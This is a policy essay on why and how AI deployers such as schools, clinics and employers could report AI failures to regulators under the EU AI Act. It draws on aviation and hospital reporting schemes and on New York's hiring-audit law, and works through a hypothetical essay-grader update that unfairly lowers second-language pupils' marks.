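Doctors have a professional duty to report dangers to patients, even when reporting harms the clinic, and many teachers would feel the same about unfair marks. Hospitals in the FDA's MedSun network sent mostly voluntary reports without payment, which financial incentives alone would not explain. But some US hospitals failed to report deaths involving medical devices despite both this duty and a legal requirement to report.

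Concern for reputation can encourage or discourage reporting. A school that reports a biased grader may look careless for having bought it, or honest for having said so, and it looks worst if a newspaper finds the problem first. Dependence on the provider usually discourages reporting, because the school needs the provider's help to repair the grader and may have no time to replace it before the next exams.

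The model also represents an organisation as one person. The teacher who notices the problem gains little by raising it, and may have to admit confirming 30 marks without reading the essays. The head teacher who would send the report may have chosen the software.

Most of the benefit of reporting a failure goes to other people. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that an AI developer that shares an incident suffers harms such as bad publicity, while everyone who learns from the incident benefits. The same applies to the school, whose warning might help 300 others.

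Public databases that rely on goodwill attract few contributors. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined two that accept reports from anyone but offer no incentive to submit them. In May 2024 the AI Incident Database held 657 incidents, and four named individuals had submitted about half of them. Such volunteers work largely from news stories, so they cannot supply information that a school has not disclosed.

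### Incentives under the AI Act

Article 99 of the Act allows fines on deployers that breach Article 26 of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. A firm with a turnover of €5 million therefore risks at most €150,000, somewhat less than the penalty in the example. Each member state decides how far its authorities may fine public bodies, so a state school could face no fine. In that case, the left side of the inequality is zero, and the school will report only for reasons outside the model.

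An authority that sets a fine must consider whether the organisation itself reported the breach. This gives a deployer some reason to report, but it can still be fined if it does.

A deployer that gives an early warning, the most useful kind of report, must also suspend use. Article 26(5) explicitly requires suspension when a deployer has reason to think that normal use may present a risk, but not when it reports a serious incident that has already happened. An early warning can therefore disrupt a deployer's work more than a report after the harm. If the school suspended its grader in June, teachers would have to mark at least the 300 essays by second-language pupils by hand, which would take 100 hours at 20 minutes each. A clinic that switched off its deterioration alert would need more nurses or have to accept that some patients might collapse unnoticed.

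Organisations often keep using an AI system after it has caused harm. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) used two language models to code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases retained. In cases of informational, economic and societal harm where someone could have stopped the system, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional. The incidents do not show how deployers would behave under a duty to suspend, but they suggest that a technical means of switching a system off is seldom enough. The school would also need to decide in advance who can suspend the grader and how teachers will finish the marking.

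Latham & Watkins warn that reports of serious incidents often lead authorities to act, and that the possible measures include recalls and sales bans. One school's report could therefore take the grader away from every other school. The provider would know which school reported the incident, because a deployer must inform the provider before the authority. This order is sensible because the provider may be able to fix the fault within hours, but it also gives the provider a chance to argue that the school misused the product, shortly before the two negotiate a renewal.

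Confidentiality clauses add to the pressure, because they can deter a school from warning neighbouring schools about a pattern it can't yet explain. The United States has dealt with this problem in one industry, through rules that followed from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. They stop developers of certified health-record software from restricting what customers say about its usability, its security or their experience with it. The AI Act contains no comparable rule.

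Two other EU laws make reporting somewhat safer. The whistleblower directive protects a teacher or nurse who reports a breach of the AI Act from dismissal and other retaliation, but it does not protect the school or clinic. The new product liability directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets injured people claim against its manufacturer without proving fault. A clinic that documents a defect in its alert may therefore help shift a patient's claim towards the manufacturer. This directive does not cover discrimination or an unfair mark, so the firm and the school have no similar reason to report.

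### Separating learning from punishment

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The FAA responded by inviting pilots to report such events, and soon had NASA collect the reports instead, because pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences.

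The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System has run since 1976. NASA analysts read each report, contact the pilot if they need more detail, and then remove anything that identifies the people involved. The FAA may not use the reports for enforcement, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the penalty if the pilot reported the violation to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover deliberate acts or pilots the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

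This arrangement gives pilots a reason to report, because a report adds no liability and can protect them from a penalty. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a deployer that reports its own breach can at best expect a smaller fine.

The EU has combined a duty to report with protection for people who report. When the European Commission (2012) proposed new aviation rules, it attributed missing reports partly to people's fear that their employers would punish them or the state would prosecute them for their own mistakes. In a 2013 note, the Council of the European Union described the aim as a "non-punitive environment" and recorded a dispute over how to define gross negligence, which determines where protection ends.

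The result, Regulation 376/2014, obliges pilots, engineers and others to report listed events within 72 hours. Employers may not punish staff on the basis of a report, and member states may not start proceedings over an inadvertent breach they learned of only from the report. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law still applies. The list of events continues to grow and now covers systems that behave abnormally after an information security incident, such as a malware infection (Papageorgiou, 2026, *EU occurrence reporting rules now include information security*).

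Kolomiiets puts the EU's central collection at roughly 2.3 million occurrences, reported through 65 authorities. That shows a duty to report can coexist with protection for people who report, but not how many reports the protection produced. Legal protection also does not remove the fear of reporting. In interviews Kolomiiets cites, pilots operating in Greece described how worries about blame, stigma and their careers suppress reports.

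A 2005 law protects US hospitals differently. A hospital can send its analysis of an error to a registered patient safety organisation, and that analysis becomes privileged, so a patient who sues generally cannot obtain it. The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record. A similar rule for AI deployers would protect the clinic's discussion of why nobody answered a page at 03:12, but not the log showing when the page went out.

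Michael Chatzipanagiotis, a legal scholar, has proposed bringing the aviation approach into the AI Act. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), his proposal would separate reporting from liability and set up independent bodies to investigate incidents. Ansari supports the independent bodies, arguing that when investigators aren't independent, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. Under the present Act, market surveillance authorities both investigate failures and punish them, so they would be poorly placed to receive deployers' reports of their own failures.

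### Evidence for victims

Legal protection for reports can shield negligence. A clinic might file a confidential report about late pages, change nothing, and rely on the privilege to withhold the report when a patient's family sues. The family would then lack the best evidence that the clinic knew about the problem. Pupils and job applicants are in an even weaker position, because they may not realise the software made a mistake unless the deployer tells them.

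Courts have had to decide what the American privilege covers. After Marie Charles suffered a severe neurological injury at a Florida hospital, her family asked for its reports on adverse incidents. The hospital argued that many of them were privileged because it had placed them in its patient safety system. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court held that the federal privilege did not cover reports that state law required the hospital to make, so the hospital could not withhold them from patients by placing them in that system.

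Defenders of protection reply that organisations afraid of blame will spend their money on lawyers instead of safety. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) presents this argument from the book *Just Culture* by Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot. The paper also describes Boeing, whose internal culture encouraged unsafe design choices even though the industry is known for encouraging openness. Protecting people who speak up does not make their managers act on what they hear.

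The two aims also lead to different records. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on input from 23 experts about security incidents involving AI agents and concluded that the purpose of incident reporting remains undefined. A report might help engineers reproduce a failure, or it might have to serve as forensic evidence in court. A teacher's candid guess about what went wrong is useful to engineers but could hurt the school in court.

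In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim reviewed reporting in nine US industries and found that few systems serve both learning and accountability. They attribute this to the two goals needing opposing designs, since the prospect of a fine deters voluntary reports to a regulator. They suggest that policymakers may need a separate system for each goal.

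The European Commission's draft guidance, however, describes Article 73 reports as both an early warning system and a way to hold providers, and "to a certain extent" users, accountable. EU law does separate uses of information for AI systems built into very large online platforms, which fall under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. Under the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Commission may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Legislators could write a similar limit for reports from schools and clinics.

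There is a better case for protecting reports and honest mistakes while keeping logs, marks and medical records available to the people they concern. This would reduce the liability a deployer adds by reporting, but not eliminate it, because a report may still prompt someone to ask for those records. Individuals also have a stronger claim to protection than organisations do. For example, a nurse who missed one page may have been covering two wards because of the clinic's staffing decisions.

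### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, or scores them favourably.

The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, that generally means the tool's output must outweigh every other criterion or override a human conclusion. The employer decides for itself whether its tool meets this test and does not have to tell anyone the result. A firm whose recruiters open only the ten top-ranked files could decide that the ranking is one factor among several, and then publish nothing.

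For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. An employer without a published audit may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. Outsiders can't tell which, and the study is named for this ambiguity. The 18 reports therefore don't show that only 5% of employers complied.

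The State Comptroller's December 2025 audit found that the city's enforcement was also weak. The responsible department relied on complaints and had received only two in about two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found 17 potential cases among the same companies. The auditors also tested the city's helpline with calls about the law, and most of those calls never reached the department. Few applicants could have complained anyway, because they would have had to know that an employer had used a tool without telling them.

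Firms had little incentive to comply from the start. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500. Each day of use can count as a separate violation, but that matters little when the city finds almost none. An audit costs money, and one that shows a tool favouring men gives rejected women evidence for a much larger discrimination claim. A firm that considered only its own costs would have had a strong incentive to conclude that the law did not apply to it.

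The AI Act avoids part of this problem. A provider that considers its listed system exempt from the high-risk rules must document its reasoning and register the system, so authorities can see which providers have claimed an exemption. Deployers still judge whether an event is serious enough to report, and DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many terms in the definition of a serious incident vague or undefined. New York's experience suggests that many deployers will choose not to report unclear cases unless an authority sometimes checks the organisations that reported nothing.

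### Too many reports

Stronger incentives to report can also produce too many reports. The economist Előd Takáts modeled this in a 2011 paper on "crying wolf" in banking. Banks must report suspicious transactions, and can be fined for not reporting one that turns out to be money laundering. A bank knows more than the government about how suspicious each transaction is, but it can't prove what it knew at the time. As fines rise, it reports weaker and weaker suspicions to protect itself. At the extreme it reports everything, and the government learns no more than if it had reported nothing. Takáts found that US data on reports and prosecutions were consistent with the model.

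The same thing can happen with essay graders. A school that is unsure whether it has found a real failure will multiply the expected penalty by the chance that the failure is real, and report it if the result exceeds the cost of reporting. If filing a report costs €500 and gives full legal protection, and the expected penalty is €4,000, the school will report anything with more than a 12.5% chance of being real. If the expected penalty rises to €20,000, the threshold falls to 2.5%.

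Suppose an authority can investigate 200 reports a year. At first, schools send 200, of which 60 describe real defects, and the authority finds all 60. After the penalty rises, they send 20,000, of which 80 describe real defects. If the authority can't tell the reports apart, it will find fewer than one real defect a year on average.

Takáts recommends lower fines and a fee for each report. With the €20,000 expected penalty, a €2,000 fee would bring the threshold back to 12.5%. Charging AI deployers a fee now would be a mistake, because the evidence from hospitals and New York's employers suggests that under-reporting is the more likely problem. Routine counts also don't dilute urgent warnings, since a school that reports its number of changed marks every term isn't claiming that any of them is suspicious.

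American banks already work under most of the conditions that would make AI deployers report more. US law protects banks from civil claims over their reports, penalizes them heavily for not reporting, and forbids them to tell customers about them. An AI authority could be more lenient if it gave schools legal protection and a short form, because a report that costs €500 is cheaper than not reporting once the chance of a €200,000 penalty exceeds 0.25%.

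## Which arrangements could carry deployer evidence to regulators?

A school that wants to report a fault needs somewhere to send the evidence, and the authority that receives it needs staff who can use it. EU legislators could choose among at least six arrangements, which differ mainly in how much data leaves the school, clinic or firm.

### Six arrangements

| Arrangement | Data flow | Legal change needed in the EU | Who pays | Main way it fails |
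|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports only | Deployers and providers report serious incidents and risks to the authority | None | Deployers and providers | Nobody recognises the failure as reportable |
| Summaries through the provider | Deployers send counts to the provider, which sends totals to the authority | A duty to send specified counts at both steps | Mostly providers | The provider picks totals that hide the problem |
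| Paid panel | Recruited deployers check samples and send the results to the authority | None, if volunteers send anonymous counts | The authority | The fault occurs only outside the panel |
| Queries on local records | The authority sends a question, and deployers run it and return totals | A duty to keep records in a common format and answer queries | Deployers and their software suppliers, unless the state helps | Records are missing or incompatible |
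| Continuous feed of full logs | Every log entry goes to the authority | A law allowing routine transfer of personal data | The authority and providers | The authority holds private data on everyone but lacks outcomes |
| Preservation for inspection | Records stay where they are until the authority orders their holders to keep them | A preservation power for national authorities and longer minimum retention | Deployers and providers | The order comes after deletion |

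The AI Act already provides for incident reports. The easiest addition would be for providers to send regulators summaries of deployers' evidence, because a provider that hosts the software already knows the version and the number of uses. The Commission's pending template for monitoring plans could list the counts to collect, but providers will be free to ignore it.

A paid panel would resemble the FDA's MedSun network, except that its members would check a random sample of outputs and count every use. Payment would let small schools take part. Local queries would work like the FDA's Sentinel system. A continuous feed would go further than airlines' flight-data sharing, which gives the regulator only pooled results.

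Preservation is the least legally developed of the six arrangements. The AI Office can order companies to keep records, but only for systems that it alone oversees. Perez surveyed 40 instruments of AI governance and found none that fully specified what must be preserved when someone stops a system. Perez proposes giving authorities and independent evaluators enforceable access to the evidence they need to decide whether to stop a system.

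### An update that lowers marks at 400 schools

Suppose 400 schools use the same essay grader for coursework in 2029. Each school uses it to mark 100 essays a month, 20 of them by second-language pupils. On 1 March the provider installs an update, and the grader starts giving these pupils half a grade less on average, while other pupils' marks stay the same.

A teacher is unlikely to see this in any one essay, because two competent examiners often disagree by more than half a grade. Suppose the gap between the grader's mark and a second examiner's has a standard deviation of one grade. If examiners re-mark n randomly chosen essays in February and another n in March, the standard error of the change in the average gap is √(2/n) grades.

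| Who re-marks | Second-language essays re-marked each month | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|
| One school | 2 | 1.0 grade |
| A panel of 20 schools, 10 essays each | 200 | 0.1 grade |
| All 400 schools, 2 essays each | 800 | 0.05 grade |

The drop is half a standard error for one school, too small to distinguish from ordinary disagreements, but five standard errors for the panel, which chance would almost never produce. Examiners' own prejudice against unidiomatic English wouldn't bias the comparison as long as it was the same in both months. A new essay topic might, so the panel should also re-mark other pupils' essays and check that their marks didn't drop too.

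The six arrangements would perform very differently.

| Arrangement | Who notices | How soon | What proof exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports only | Perhaps a teacher or parent who compares several pupils | After the summer results, or never | A few disputed essays |
| Summaries through the provider | The provider, if schools count second-language pupils separately | In July, with termly summaries | More overrides since the update |
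| Paid panel | The authority | Early April | Second marks that reveal a drop of about half a grade |
| Queries on local records | The authority, if it asks about language | April, with a monthly query | A wider gap between the two groups at most schools |
| Continuous feed of full logs | The authority, if the logs identify second-language pupils | Within days or weeks | The same gap, dated to the update |
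| Preservation for inspection | Nobody, until a signal comes from elsewhere | After that signal | Marks from both versions for the same essays, if everything survives |

Teachers who confirm a low mark have nothing to report, and a school that suspects a problem may decide it has too few cases to count as "large scale" under the Commission's draft guidance. Summaries sent through the provider help only if they report each group of pupils separately. Suppose teachers' overrides rise from 4% to 10% for second-language pupils and stay at 4% for everyone else. The overall rate rises only to 5.2%, which a provider could attribute to a strict new head of English.

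The full logs have a similar weakness despite their size. Second-language pupils write a fifth of the essays, so the average mark falls by only a tenth of a grade, which a harder topic could also explain. An authority with 40,000 log entries a month and no language field would know less about this fault than one with 200 re-marked essays. The authority could use software to guess each pupil's first language from the essays, but that would mean profiling children to test a product.

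The panel could easily miss a local fault. If a setting caused the problem at only four of the 400 schools, a random panel of 20 would have about a 19% chance of including any of them. Routine counts from every school would be more likely to show the authority where to look.

Preserved records would supply the strongest proof. The authority could have the provider run the same essays through the old and new versions. If second-language essays lost half a grade and the others did not, the update would be the cause. This test requires the essays, the pupils' language status and a working copy of the old version. The minimum retention period covers only logs, so a preservation order would have to name the other items, including any outside language model that the grader used. If the first signal is a cluster of complaints in September, the provider may already have deleted the February logs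 that would show how the old version marked in practice.

A small panel, basic counts from every deployer and a power to freeze records would therefore complement each other. The panel would have detected this fault in April, five months before those complaints, and the authority could have frozen the records while the evidence still existed.

### A minimum record

Most of these arrangements depend on deployers counting the same things. A record with eight fields would cover the essentials. The example is one school's record for the month after the update.

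| Field | Example | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Essay grader 4.2 | Comparing versions instead of averaging over them |
| Period | 1–31 March 2029 | Matching a change to an update or a news story |
| Number of uses | 100 essays | Turning counts into rates |
| Overrides | 9, counting any change of mark | Noticing cheaply that staff disagree more than before |
| Complaints | 1 | Finding failures that staff missed |
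| Checked outputs | 10 | Telling "no errors" apart from "nobody looked" |
| Errors found | 2, each a full grade or more | Estimating the error rate |
| Method of checking | Random sample, examiner did not see the grader's mark | Deciding which schools' figures can be combined |

How the essays are chosen matters as much as how many errors are found. Two errors in ten randomly chosen essays suggest an error rate of 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. Comparable samples from 400 schools would make the estimate precise. If schools sent only essays that pupils had complained about, regulators couldn't estimate the overall rate from them, however many schools took part.

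The grader's software could fill in the version, period and number of uses. It could also fill in the overrides if teachers make them in the program. Staff would have to supply the rest. They could mark each entry as known, estimated or unknown, as Sidhu and colleagues recommend for incident reports, so that no one mistakes a guess for a measurement.

These eight fields would not reveal the fault at the 400 schools, because they do not separate second-language pupils. Each school would need a second set of counts for that group. Such small counts could identify a pupil, so a trusted body might have to combine the schools' figures before the authority sees them. It is also impossible to list every relevant group in advance. If the update had harmed dyslexic pupils instead, counts by language would not have shown it, and the authority would have needed a local query to find it.

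Some questions will remain unanswerable. Mengesha and colleagues advise analysts to give no estimate when the highest plausible figure is more than 100 times the lowest. An authority that received 400 records in which the "checked outputs" field is mostly zero should likewise not publish an error rate.

### Who would receive the records?

EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act, but many were still deciding in 2026. In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 member states, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament. By mid-June, the Future of Life Institute counted nine states that had designated both kinds of authority the Act requires, 12 that had done so partly or had plans to, and six that had designated none.

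Over the summer, it became clearer which bodies would enforce the EU AI Act. In September, *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) listed 72 bodies in 30 European countries, 41 of them market surveillance authorities. Two-thirds of the countries divide the work among existing regulators. The number of authorities may be higher, since the Future of Life Institute lists 15 in Ireland alone. A teacher there might not know which authority to write to, and the one that received the letter might not know that another had a similar letter.

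Germany has published unusually detailed figures on the staff and money its main AI authority needs. Its implementing law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), was published on 28 July, almost a year after the EU deadline. The main authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, which also regulates telecommunications and energy. *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses* (Schäfer, Hoppermann and colleagues, 2026), a parliamentary budget report, estimates that it needs 35.2 specialist posts and 9.8 support posts, plus €6.5 million a year for items such as IT, a test environment for companies and a link to the EU database.

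Those posts have to cover much more than evidence from schools. The FDA employed the equivalent of 20 people just to run MedSun, which had about 300 hospitals. Thirty-five specialists could run a panel for one or two kinds of AI system but could not read a continuous feed from every high-risk system in Germany. The number of people at work may also differ from the number of planned posts. On 1 January 2026 the agency's telecommunications branch had the equivalent of 34 full-time staff supervising the AI Act and the Digital Services Act together, according to a government answer to the Bundestag.

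State schools raise a further difficulty. The government's bill (Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689*, 2026) let each of Germany's 16 states, or Länder, choose the authorities that supervise its public bodies. On that wording, the Bundesnetzagentur would oversee a private company that sells an essay grader, while up to 16 other authorities would oversee the schools that use it. The authority with the power to correct the grader would therefore not be the one with the evidence about its use.

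If the 400 schools were spread evenly, each Land would have 25. With two re-marked essays per school, the half-grade drop would be 2.5 standard errors, enough to justify a closer look. A Land with only eight of the schools would probably miss the drop. The Länder and municipalities are expected to bear €33.1 million of the law's estimated annual cost of €49.4 million, but the industry association KI Bundesverband doubts in its *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf* (2026) that all of them can find the staff. It also objects that a company selling to schools may have to deal with 16 authorities, so it has its own reasons to prefer a single regulator. Parliament responded to these concerns by adding a joint federal and state committee and strengthening a coordination centre at the Bundesnetzagentur, which will offer training and recommend how to carry out inspections. That centre would be a natural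 place to combine the schools' counts.

The number of staff posts at an authority is a poor guide to whether anyone there can audit a language model or run a sequential test. The European Commission's *Article 70* requires member states to report every two years on their authorities' funding and staff and to assess whether these are adequate. The next reports are due in August 2027, four months before the first deployer duties begin.

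### Logging standards

Two draft standards, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, deal with what an AI system should log. The European standard builds on the international one and relates logging to the AI Act's requirements. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that international committees do the technical groundwork so that the European bodies need not repeat it. Neither standard was final in June 2026, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* still listed the international one as a final draft in September.

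The European logging standard is behind schedule. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the bodies responsible, adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to have the AI Act standards ready by the end of 2026. According to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the logging draft went out for formal comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027. That date is about six months before the duties start, and the European Commission must still review the standard before providers that follow it can be legally presumed to comply. The two bodies have shown they can complete such standards, adopting one on quality management in July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026).

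The European draft would fill some gaps in the Act. It has separate clauses on events that support the provider's monitoring and events that help the deployer monitor the system. If a foreseeable harm is irreversible, the draft also says logs must be kept until someone can identify and attribute the harm. A pupil who loses a university place because of a wrong mark has arguably suffered such a harm, so the provider of a grading system could have to keep its logs well beyond six months.

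But the draft has a narrow idea of traceability, which is that an authority should be able to reconstruct from the logs whether the system worked like the version the provider put on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. After the March update, the grader could pass that test at all 400 schools while still marking unfairly, because the unfair marks came from the version on the market.

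Providers that follow a common standard may still produce logs that an authority cannot combine. *EU AI Act: AI system logging* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, describes a draft of the international standard that covers routine operation, automated checks and human interventions. The draft offers a sample data structure but does not require a fixed one. Two providers could both comply even if one recorded the new mark when a teacher changed it and the other recorded only whether the teacher had overridden the system. Both standards are also written mainly for providers, so neither is likely to make a school record second marks or complaints. The Commission's guidance or a new law would have to set the minimum record.

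### Proposals for reform

One proposal is for deployers to notify the provider and the authority at the same time. The provider would learn of a fault as soon as it does now, but could no longer pressure the school before the authority heard about it. But authorities would receive more reports of problems that the provider could have explained in an hour. A form that let the provider add its reply within a few days would deal with most of these.

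Another arrangement is to give authorities a deadline for answering deployers. The Act gives authorities seven days to take measures after they receive a provider's report, so a school that sends its own warning may hear nothing. US hospital engineers valued MedSun because someone replied. Even with a deadline, an understaffed office might send only form letters. Authorities could more realistically promise an acknowledgement within a week and, some weeks later, a short statement of whether they had opened an investigation and whether other schools had reported the same problem.

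Common templates have wide support, but the three that Sidhu and colleagues compare request different information. The European Commission's draft form concentrates on identifying the product, down to its software version. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asks more about how the system was used. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, asks for more technical documents. The Commission's form covers only harm to users. In the school, the user is the teacher, so the form has no obvious place to report a pupil's unfair mark.

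Sidhu and colleagues offer their own template, with separate fields for users and other people harmed, and an incident number that links the first report to later ones. A reporter can send basic facts immediately and add the causes later, which suits a school that cannot inspect the software. The template has no field for the total number of uses or the method used to check the outputs. It would work well for describing one incident, but an authority would still need the minimum record to calculate a rate.

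Dixon and Frase of CSET would go further and require reports of all incidents, including near misses. Supporters argue that harms too small to matter individually can be serious in total, and the half-grade drop is a good example. But a duty to report near misses would not have revealed the drop, because no teacher recognised any single mark as a near miss. The duty might mainly produce thousands of reports about outages and obvious errors, which 35 specialists would have to sort.

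Mumtaz and colleagues propose a programme that would start before deployment and include continuous monitoring and preparation for incidents. They found signs of compliance with the Act's monitoring article in 87.5% of the incidents that organisations detected themselves, compared with 5.3% of those that outsiders detected. But they used how an incident was detected as one of the signs of compliance, so much of the difference follows from their definition, and the result supports the programme less than it appears to.

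In November 2026, the Future of Life Institute asked for stronger protection of third parties who give the Commission information in cases that the AI Office handles itself. A school that depends on its AI provider would benefit, but only in those cases. National authorities would need a similar rule to cover most deployers.

### The burden on small deployers

Checking takes far more time than filling in a form. If re-marking an essay takes 20 minutes and an examiner's time costs €40 an hour, re-marking ten essays a month would cost each school about €1,300 over a ten-month year, or about €530,000 for all 400 schools. A panel of 20 schools that each re-mark 20 essays a month, half of them by second-language pupils, would detect the half-grade drop almost as reliably for about €53,000, plus the cost of the authority's staff.

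Even with funding, some small deployers have too few staff or cases to check their own tools well. A village school with one English teacher has no second examiner, and a firm that hires three people a year could not learn much from checking its own CV tool. Legislators could exempt such deployers from routine checks and ask them only for the fields that software can fill in. But exempting all small deployers would hide the places where failures may be most common. The authority should therefore recruit some of them to its panel and pay outside examiners to do the checking.

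### Surveillance of pupils, patients and staff

A continuous feed of deployers' logs would give the state a copy of every essay, applicant ranking or deterioration score they contained. Pupils who knew this might avoid writing about their families, and patients might be less open with a nurse. Full logs add little when regulators can find the same fault in a modest sample, so collecting them routinely is hard to justify.

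Counts are less intrusive, but they can expose staff. Although the minimum record deliberately has no field for the user's name, "9 overrides" at a school with one English teacher refers to that teacher, and the count of unanswered pages at a small clinic may refer to two nurses. A head teacher might interpret frequent overrides as stubbornness or rare ones as laziness.

Teachers who expected employers to judge them by their overrides would adjust those overrides to look reasonable, and the authority would be measuring their caution instead of the grader's errors. A law that required a record of overrides should therefore forbid employers to use it to appraise or discipline staff. Works councils would have reason to insist on this ban, which would also protect the quality of the data.
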